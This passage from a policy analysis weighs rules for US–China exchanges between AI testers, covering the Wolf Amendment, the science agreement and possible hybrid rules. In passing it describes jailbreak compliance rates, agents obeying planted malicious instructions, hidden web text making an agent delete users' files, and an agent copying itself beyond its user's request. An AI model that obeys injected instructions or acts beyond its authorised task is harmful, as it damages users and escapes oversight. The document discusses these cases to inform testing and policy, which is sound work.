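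- How to classify AI risks, including which kinds of model behavior count as a serious loss of control.
- Which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if it fails to report one.
- How to place AI governance in a wider framework in which China participates fully and more countries have a voice.

The second item is more demanding than anything American officials have described in public. Bessent has spoken of a channel for warnings, but a deadline and a consequence for silence would make its use mandatory. The first item is closest to the work of testers. Officials can agree without technical help that a loss of control is dangerous, but they would need tests to tell a serious case from a trivial one.

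### Whether the November round took place

Bessent gave the clearest official sign that testing would be on the agenda. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a repost of The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

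Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump listed "super intelligence" along with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Xinhua's account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue.

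Bessent did not mention one either when he described the results on television the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. That would extend the 2024 position on nuclear weapons to other military action. Xinhua's account contains only Xi's general remark about human control, so the two governments may describe the commitment differently.

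On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") still gave November as the date of the next session, so it is unclear whether the session took place. Officials may have held it quietly in Shenzhen, treated the leaders' conversation as a substitute, or postponed it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be a natural occasion for a delayed session.

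There is also no public list of participants. CAISI, CnAISDA and the Chinese laboratories that test models do not appear in either side's account of the September or November meetings. Technical staff may have advised the delegations privately, but the publicly known participants so far have been political leaders and economic officials. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin essay, thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Officials would struggle to discuss this in detail without people who know how to test such systems.

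The dialogue has not softened American technology policy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. In the interview in which he praised the military understanding, Bessent also defended such controls and said American laboratories had to stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. MacCarthy and Schonander recommended keeping safety talks separate from the dispute over chips, and in November both governments appeared to be doing so.

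### Which US participants the Wolf Amendment binds

The current text of the Wolf Amendment, section 526 of the January 2026 spending act, names only NASA and OSTP. The Treasury, the State Department and CAISI can therefore meet Chinese officials about AI without a certification.

| US body | Public role in the AI talks | Named in section 526? | Yearly bill that normally funds it |
|---|---|---|---|
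| Treasury | Leads the 2026 talks | No | Financial Services and General Government |
| State Department | Co-led the Geneva delegation | No | National Security and State Department |
| National Security Council | Co-led the Geneva delegation | No | Financial Services and General Government |
| CAISI, through NIST | None announced | No | Commerce, Justice, Science |
| OSTP | None announced | Yes | Commerce, Justice, Science |

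OSTP advises the president on AI policy, and its director, Michael Kratsios, would be an obvious member of an American delegation. But OSTP would normally pay for his time and travel out of restricted funds. This would be true even if another department ran the meeting, as happened with one of the dialogues in the 2011 dispute over John Holdren. The Justice Department would probably defend Kratsios as it defended Holdren, but the appropriations committees could still cut OSTP's budget.

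A similar problem could arise if three senior CAISI officials move to the White House as planned and answer to both Kratsios and the National Cyber Director. Section 526 does not name the cyber director's office, and a different annual bill normally funds it. The officials' ability to meet a Chinese tester without a certification might therefore depend on which of the two offices paid them.

Congress could easily extend the ban to CAISI. The Commerce, Justice, Science bill normally funds NIST as well as NASA and OSTP, so a drafter would only have to add a name to the ban's list. Congress has edited the list before, adding the National Space Council and then leaving it out of the 2026 act. The stopgap law that keeps the current text in force expires on 11 December 2026, and Congress could change the wording in the next full-year bill.

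If legislators added NIST to Section 526, they would also restrict its work with China on subjects such as physical measurements and fire safety. Adding only CAISI would be more precise, but the center has changed its name before, so the drafter would need to cover any successor. Neither change would reach the Treasury officials who now lead the talks, because Section 526 restricts money "made available by this Act" and the Treasury gets its money from another bill. To cover them, Congress would have to put a similar rider in that bill or pass a permanent law.

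Some oversight already exists without a ban. The appropriations committees would learn of a CAISI trip to Shanghai from the Commerce Department's quarterly travel reports, but they would not necessarily learn of a video call.

### Why the science agreement plays no part

In September, China and the US held their first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", during the eighth round of those consultations, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier.

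China's Ministry of Science and Technology and OSTP run the STA's joint commission, while Bessent and He Lifeng run the economic consultations. None of the announcements about the dialogue or the incident channel mentions the STA. This is not surprising, because the State Department treats AI as outside the agreement, and governments do not need a science agreement to talk.

In the DigiChina forum, Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China argued that another product of the Beijing summit, a Board of Investment chaired by Bessent, would give the Treasury more influence over which technologies count as sensitive. Combs thinks the Treasury considers national security paramount but is readier than other agencies to see economic benefits. Putting AI talks under the same leadership as the trade consultations may help them survive, since both governments want the consultations to continue. It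 could also turn the AI talks into leverage in disputes over tariffs or chips. The Treasury does not test AI models, so it would have to borrow that expertise from CAISI or elsewhere.

NIST has an older connection to the STA. In May 1979 the Commerce Department signed a protocol with China on metrology and standards that covered the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called. What happened to this work after the STA lapsed in August 2024 depends on whether the later arrangements had their own end dates or ended with the STA. Outsiders cannot easily check, although the House Oversight Committee's request for a full count of agreements may clear this up.

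Even if the protocol is still active, it would be a weak basis for AI testing. Metrologists from two countries can compare how they measure a kilogram without revealing anything of military value, but comparing how they measure a model's hacking ability could reveal something that matters militarily. A State Department reviewer could also reasonably decide that such a comparison falls under AI, not metrology.

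### Bills that would restrict AI contacts

Some members of Congress want to end these contacts by law. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the broadest proposal, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American investors with a cheap and capable model. The bill would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China. It would also bar American companies and researchers from developing AI in China or with certain Chinese organizations, and from investing in Chinese AI.

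Hawley aimed the bill at the AI industry and its researchers, not at diplomats, so Bessent could probably still discuss an incident channel if the bill became law. A joint experiment by an American laboratory and the Shanghai AI Laboratory would be much riskier, because designing a test of an AI model can count as AI research. The Senate referred the bill to a committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

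Legislators who want to strengthen CAISI have taken a milder approach. In 2024, Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given CAISI's predecessor a basis in law and directed officials to form a coalition on AI standards with like-minded governments. China would probably not have qualified, but the bill would still have allowed CAISI to talk with the Chinese government. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

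Supporters of tighter research security have also tried to use the yearly defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House included Representative John Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act in its defense bill for fiscal year 2026. The provision would have denied federal science funding to researchers who were working, or had worked, with institutions linked to foreign adversaries. Universities and scientific societies objected, and House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final law in December 2025. In October 2026, the House Select Committee on China was still urging Congress to pass Moolenaar's later proposal, the SIRA Act, which addresses much the same problem.

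Either of Moolenaar's bills could reduce the number of outside experts available for talks, though neither is designed to control what government employees may discuss with their foreign counterparts. CAISI is small, and academics do much of the research on how to test models. An American professor who depends on federal grants might decline to attend a technical meeting with a Chinese laboratory, even if the Treasury had organized it. NASA's experience suggests that some people would stay away even from lawful meetings.

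### Testing with other countries

American testers already work with foreign counterparts through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which does not include China. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

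In the network's first joint exercise, testers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore examined the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were missing from a text it had been given. They wanted to compare their methods more than to judge the model, and they found that small differences in how they set up a test or hosted the model could change the results.

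A second exercise, led by Singapore, tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried them on two models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around the safeguards. Both software and human reviewers judged the answers, which let the testers check how reliable the automated scores were. A third exercise tested AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

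The first two exercises used models with publicly available weights, so nobody had to give a foreign government access to a secret system. A Chinese laboratory could have run the same tests on the same models, and it would have known more than most participants about the Mandarin prompts. The later work on cyberattacks would be harder to share, because a good test of an agent's hacking ability can also help train an agent to hack.

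Chinese membership in the network is as much a political question as a technical one. The founding governments are mostly American allies and partners, and some may value the network because they can speak freely in it. Chinese officials have proposed their own World AI Cooperation Organization and may not want to join the network late, under rules that others wrote. American officials could still meet Chinese experts in broader bodies. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, and in 2024 each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution in the UN General Assembly.

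The most practical existing meeting place may be a technical committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It writes international standards for AI, and the national standards bodies of both countries take part. American and Chinese experts can already debate there how to define or measure a model's reliability. Such a committee takes years to finish a standard, and its work is largely meant for publication, so it is suited to agreeing on terms and methods but not to warning about a model that has just malfunctioned.

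## Applying each model to an exchange between AI testers

### AI testing on the list of critical technologies

A rule copied from the 2024 renewal would exclude critical and emerging technologies, so its effect on AI testers depends largely on whether AI testing counts as one. When the two governments signed the renewal, the current official US list was the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024), which OSTP had coordinated among 18 departments, agencies and offices.

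The AI entry has ten subfields. One is "AI assurance and assessment techniques", which describes most of what CAISI does. Another covers technologies for improving AI safety, and a third covers synthetic data for training, tuning and testing models. An agreement that excluded everything on this list would explicitly exclude AI testing.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, contains a newer list with 14 broad areas instead of 18. The AI entry no longer mentions assessment or safety, but it still covers foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. It also includes "interpretability and control", the study of what happens inside a model and how to keep it within limits, and "adversarial robustness", a model's resistance to people who try to make it misbehave, which is what red teams test. The subfields only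 illustrate each area, so the omission does not prove that testing is excluded. A CAISI lawyer could justify a meeting slightly more easily under this text than under the 2024 list, but it does not clearly permit one.

Neither edition of the list forbids anyone to talk to China. The 2024 list is a resource that agencies "may consult", and the 2026 list sets out where they are to maintain American leadership. Officials also do not seem to have treated a subject's presence on the list as enough to exclude it from the agreement. In December 2024 the State Department gave tsunami warnings, influenza data and air-quality monitoring as examples of permitted work, although that year's list included geophysical sensing, the detection of pathogens and environmental sensing.

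The department's wording may explain this. The department said the agreement does not facilitate the "development" of these technologies, and two agencies can share air-quality readings without developing a new sensor. But AFP, citing an American official, reported a broader exclusion of cooperation "in the fields of sensitive or emerging technologies". That would exclude AI testing whatever its purpose, while the department's version would allow it as long as testing a model does not help anyone build a better one.

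### How testing overlaps with development

To find out whether a model is dangerous, a tester has to try to draw out any dangerous abilities, a process evaluators call elicitation. A single plain question is a poor test, because a model that fails at first may succeed with help. The tester rewrites the instructions, gives the model tools such as a program for running code, and lets it try many times. Sometimes the tester also trains it a little further on examples of the task.

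Suppose a model solves 10 of 100 hacking tasks when the tester simply asks, and 40 after this extra work. The second score is the better measure of risk, because a determined attacker would do the same work. But the tester has now built a more capable hacking system, and the notes on how to do it would be useful to anyone with a similar model.

A good benchmark can also guide training. An automated hacking test consists of tasks and a program that checks whether a model has solved them. A developer who obtains both can have a model attempt each task 50 times, then train it on the attempts the program marks as successful. If the tasks resemble real hacking, the model will probably get better at real hacking as well as at the test. The final scores alone would help a developer much less, though they may still show which of two training methods worked better.

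Other parts of a test overlap little with development. Testers can discuss how many attempts to run, how to report uncertainty, or how to tell whether a model has already seen the answers. Designing a human uplift trial mostly means deciding whom to recruit, how to divide them into groups and what harmless task to give them. Definitions and reporting forms reveal even less about how to build a model. All of this has some use to a developer, since better measurement helps with almost any engineering, but much of it is already in textbooks.

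Tests of safeguards pose a different problem. A list of prompts that make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon would do little to help a Chinese company develop a stronger model, but it could help a criminal misuse an existing one. The State Department's exclusion concerns development, so it alone would not cover this list. A rule for AI testers would have to cover misuse separately.

### Seven exchanges between CAISI and CnAISDA

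Suppose CAISI and CnAISDA wanted to try seven kinds of exchange over one year. Under a Wolf-style rule, Congress would name CAISI alongside NASA in section 526. Under a rule with the renewal's terms, the two governments would cooperate on basic research but not on developing critical technologies, and American agencies would review each project.

The choice of partner alone would raise questions. CAISI would probably follow NASA in counting Chinese universities as part of China, and so treat CnAISDA as covered because its address is at Tsinghua University. Having each side pay its own costs would not help, because NASA's grant terms also prohibit collaboration in which no money changes hands.

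The renewed agreement now covers only work between governments, so CnAISDA, a network of institutions, might not qualify. An exchange between CAISI and CAICT, the think tank within China's industry ministry, would more clearly qualify.

The table assumes that CAISI has solved this problem by bringing in a suitable government partner.

| Exchange | Wolf-style rule naming CAISI | Terms of the 2024 renewal |
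|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Free to read, but a call about them needs a certification | Free to read, and reviewers might accept a call as measurement science |
| Shared definitions of incidents | Needs a certification, which should be easy to justify | Probably outside the agreement, but not illegal |
| Joint tests of an open-weight model | Need a certification unless a third country takes part | Depend on whether reviewers count testing as development |
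| Private test questions on biology or hacking | CAISI could not honestly certify "no risk" | Reviewers would almost certainly refuse |
| Results on unreleased models | CAISI could not honestly certify "no risk" | Reviewers would almost certainly refuse |
| Site visit | Needs a certification | Gets the agreement's protections only as part of an approved project |
| Urgent warning | Arrives at least 30 days late without an earlier certification | Outside the agreement, but with no fixed waiting period |

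A Wolf-style rule would cover even discussions of published methods. When NIST invites comments on a draft, a laboratory in Shanghai can send some, and NIST can read them like any others. But if CAISI then wanted an hour's call to ask what the laboratory meant, it would have to consult the FBI, name the main participants and wait 30 days, even though the call would be about a document that anyone can download.

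Agreeing on shared definitions would probably be the easiest exchange to defend. For example, the two sides might decide whether an AI agent has escaped control if it copies itself to another computer after its user asked for a backup. They would also have to agree on translations, since the Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security". In China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), Mark Cohen describes the mismatch over the word "regulations" in the renewed agreement, and in the comments blames "sloppiness" that a careful review of the translation should have caught. A similar mistake in an agreement on incidents could leave the two governments expecting different warnings. Work on definitions would not be basic research, so it would probably need an arrangement separate from the science agreement, but it would involve little data or intellectual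 property for that agreement to protect.

In a joint test, both sides would download the same open-weight model and ask it the same 1,000 questions. If the model scored 62% in CAISI's test and 55% in the Chinese test, the testers would have to compare their instructions, settings and grading software to find out why. This comparison would be the most useful part of the exercise, but also the most likely to reveal elicitation methods. CAISI could reduce that risk by testing something like factual accuracy in Mandarin. The science agreement's usual practice of making results public would suit such a test, but not a test of hacking.

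Private test questions about biology or hacking show a weakness in the Wolf model. CAISI could not give them to a Chinese tester alone, but the ban on bilateral work would normally no longer apply if a tester from Singapore joined the project, even though the questions would be just as dangerous. A review under the renewal would depend on the subject, so adding a third country would make no difference, but the review covers only work under the agreement. Under either rule, laws on classified information and export controls would have to provide most of the protection.

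Results on unreleased models would stay closed for another reason. CAISI sees these models only because American developers volunteer them. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Even if CAISI could lawfully share the results, a company that learned its results had reached Beijing would probably stop volunteering its models.

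The renewal is most useful for site visits because it has terms on access, travel and detention. A Wolf-style rule cannot get an American tester into a Chinese laboratory or out of China. However, if American officials treat AI as outside the agreement, a CAISI employee in Shanghai would not have its protections.

Under the Wolf model, the ban on hosting official Chinese visitors would cover multilateral meetings in the United States as well as bilateral ones. If the ban applied to NIST's buildings, CAISI would need a certification to invite an official from China's industry ministry to a ten-country workshop there. Moving the workshop to a rented hotel would not avoid this requirement, because the ban covers facilities that an agency uses as well as those it owns.

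Suppose that on 1 June CAISI discovers that hidden text on a web page can make a popular Chinese AI agent delete its users' files. If CAISI notified Congress that day, it could warn its Chinese counterpart on 1 July. It could publish the flaw immediately, because publication is not bilateral, but attackers would learn of it at the same time as the developer. CAISI could also give the warning to the Treasury officials setting up the planned incident channel, since section 526 does not cover them. Its lawyers would still have to decide whether the staff who wrote the warning had used restricted money to "coordinate" with China.

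### How the two rules would work from month to month

The seven exchanges show what each rule would allow. A continuing relationship would also depend on how often CAISI had to ask for permission and how long it had to wait for an answer.

| | Wolf-style rule | Renewal's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No bilateral contact | Cooperation on agreed subjects, probably without AI |
| Who decides | CAISI, after consulting the FBI and notifying Congress | US agencies, in a review led by the White House |
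| What they approve | An activity | A project or data exchange |
| Speed | At least 30 days | No fixed period |
| Expiry | With the spending act, normally each year | August 2029 |
| Reciprocity | None required | A data annex calls for it |

*Research Security for America's Future in Space* gives a total of fewer than 50 NASA certifications, or about three a year. If CAISI had to certify each monthly call with Chinese testers separately, it would need 12 certifications a year for the calls alone, four times NASA's average. Staff would also have to send the agenda for a 1 March call by 30 January, before the 1 February call had happened. CAISI could try to certify a whole series of calls at once, but it would then have to describe conversations many months ahead.

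Under the Wolf model, CAISI would have to wait at least 30 days, but the wait would be predictable. Once it had consulted the FBI and sent its notice, it could go ahead when the period ended. Officials have described no deadline for the review under the renewed science agreement, so a reluctant department could delay a proposal for months without rejecting it. For an ordinary meeting, the agreement would not necessarily be faster.

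Who decides could affect the results as much as the written standard. Under the Wolf model, CAISI would sign its own certification, but the appropriations committees control its budget, and it has much less political weight than NASA. Under the renewal, a White House that wanted the AI dialogue to succeed could push a proposal through. It could also stop one after a quarrel with Beijing, even if the science had not changed.

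One advantage of a yearly rider is that Congress can revise it without China's consent as AI changes. Amending the science agreement would require that consent. If a test that seemed harmless in January turned out to be dangerous, Congress could restrict exchanges about it in its next spending act. But Congress has barely altered the Wolf Amendment's wording since adding the certification procedure, so this advantage has been mostly theoretical.

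The Wolf test also ignores what the United States would receive. An official who certified "no risk" could not weigh a small disclosure against valuable data on failures in Chinese models. The renewal's call for reciprocity is more sensible, but reciprocity would be hard to measure for AI tests. If CAISI sent 200 questions about biological weapons and received 200 about offenses against public order, it would get a very poor trade despite the equal numbers.

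### The list of closed military subjects

Congress took a different approach to military contacts. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* (1999) forbids the Secretary of Defense to authorize exchanges with the Chinese military that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" in 12 areas. Zhou (2015), an honorary fellow at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, names eight of them, including nuclear operations, surveillance, advanced logistics and military space operations. The law leaves other subjects open and requires annual reports on the contacts.

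The Heritage Foundation's *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China* explains why Congress acted. The United States had given Chinese officers broad access to its warships, exercises and military manuals, and it then emerged that China had obtained nuclear weapons technology through espionage. Congress closed the areas in which it thought Chinese officers could learn most about fighting a war, rather than ending military contact altogether.

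A similar law for AI testers might close these subjects:

- Private test questions about weapons or hacking.
- Elicitation methods and grading software that could help train a more dangerous model.
- Results on models that American companies have not released.
- Working methods for defeating a model's safeguards.

CAISI could then discuss published methods, agree on definitions and compare tests of factual accuracy without asking anyone in advance. The law would have to treat warnings separately, because a useful warning may need to explain how someone defeated a safeguard. The defense act has a comparable exception for search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations. A similar exception for AI could let CAISI send a developer enough detail to fix a fault.

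This design handles differences between subjects much better than the Wolf Amendment, which applies the same procedure to a definition as to a hacking test. The design's weakness is that someone still has to decide what counts as inappropriate exposure. A Pentagon official can check in advance that a ship tour will avoid the weapons control room, but a CAISI employee asked an unexpected question on a call may have a few seconds to decide whether the answer would reveal an elicitation method.

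Chinese officials may also resent a list that names their country. Zhou considers the defense act the most damaging long-term influence on relations between the two militaries. Erickson (2019), in *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations*, reports that Chinese officials wanted the act revised and describes their demands as "nonstarters". According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), Admiral William Fallon, then the US commander in the Pacific, also raised the question of relaxing the limits. But military contacts continued despite these complaints, which suggests that China's dislike of a list need not prevent cooperation in the areas the list leaves open.

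### What CAISI can learn without contact

CAISI can test a Chinese model whose weights are public without Beijing's permission. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also found that agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task.

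A government might hope to get results like these from a scientific exchange, and CAISI got them without giving China any private information. It has since also assessed GLM-5.2. Independent testing also means that CAISI does not have to trust a Chinese partner to be candid, because it can choose its own questions and repeat the test.

The method works unusually well for the United States because China's best open-weight models are close to the best models China has released. The strongest American models are closed, so Chinese testers cannot inspect them in the same way. CAISI therefore needs a general exchange of results less than its Chinese counterparts do. This weakens the case for giving China private test material, but it also means American officials could ask for something valuable in return for modest access.

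Testing alone leaves several gaps. CAISI cannot download a model that a Chinese company has not released. It cannot see how a company's filters work if they run separately from the published model, and it cannot learn about an accident inside a Chinese laboratory. It may also find a fault without knowing whether the developer already has a fix. A Chinese tester could tell CAISI about these things, but CAISI would often have no way to check the information.

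Independent tests can make contact harder, too. CAISI publishes its verdicts on Chinese models partly to warn American customers, and the models' developers may see them as an attack by a competitor's government. A Chinese laboratory might hesitate to discuss a weakness with CAISI if it expected CAISI to publish that weakness in its next assessment. The two sides could agree to keep a reported flaw private for a set period while the developer works on it, as security researchers commonly do with software. This would help only partly with open-weight models, because releasing a corrected version does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

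### Hybrid rules

A drafter could keep the Wolf model's ban but let CAISI certify a whole program once a year. The certification would name the subjects, the Chinese institutions and the planned meetings, and give standing permission to send and receive urgent warnings. CAISI would wait 30 days at the start of each year rather than before each call. NASA's permission to coordinate with China over Chang'e 4 lasted for that mission, so there is some precedent for approving a continuing contact.

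The "no risk" test makes the Wolf Amendment hard to apply to a long exchange between AI testers. An official could perhaps certify a short meeting with a fixed agenda, but nobody can honestly promise that a year of technical conversations will reveal nothing useful. Careful officials would refuse to sign, and others would treat the certification as a formality. Congress could replace the test with a judgment that the benefits outweigh the risks, but supporters of the amendment value it largely because it doesn't leave that judgment to agencies.

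Another hybrid would allow contact by default but prohibit it on a short list of subjects, as the defense act does. CAISI would keep a record of each exchange and send Congress a summary within ten days, and a panel would revise the list every six months. Testers could arrange a routine call quickly, and lawmakers would know much more about these exchanges than they do about projects under the science agreement.

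Critics could reply that a report sent ten days later cannot undo a disclosure. Several harmless answers may also reveal something sensitive when combined. A Chinese tester might ask in March which tools CAISI gives a model, in April how many attempts it allows and in May how it chooses the best one. Together, the answers would give the tester much of an elicitation method. CAISI could have a specialist review technical material before each meeting, but if the review covered every likely answer, it would start to resemble the procedure the hybrid was meant to avoid.

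The two governments could also sign a separate agreement on AI testing. It would use the renewal's terms on access, detention, data and disputes, but would name the permitted tests instead of using the phrase "basic research". Congress would get advance notice of the agreement, but not of every call under it. The bill that the U.S. House of Representatives passed in 2024 would have required 15 days' notice for science agreements with China, compared with 30 days in earlier proposals described by the Congressional Research Service.

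This option would give American testers the most protection in China, but it depends on Beijing's consent. Chinese negotiators could ask for concessions on chips in return, and the permitted tests might be out of date before anyone signed. Attaching the agreement to the existing STA would create another obstacle, because OSTP leads the American side of the joint commission and the Wolf Amendment restricts OSTP. A Commerce Department agreement outside the STA would avoid this.

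A more cautious rule would allow technical work only in groups that include a third country, and reserve direct contact between CAISI and its Chinese counterparts for warnings. Singapore might be a suitable host because it has already led a joint exercise on safeguards in several languages, including Mandarin. CAISI could take part without presenting the work as a partnership with Beijing, and testers from other countries could help explain conflicting results.

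But CAISI and its counterparts would then speak directly only in an emergency, when they would have the least time to check who they were talking to or whether a warning was genuine. They could practice with invented incidents several times a year, but even that would require agreeing on contacts, terms and how much detail to send. The rule would therefore have to allow some direct technical discussion before any emergency.
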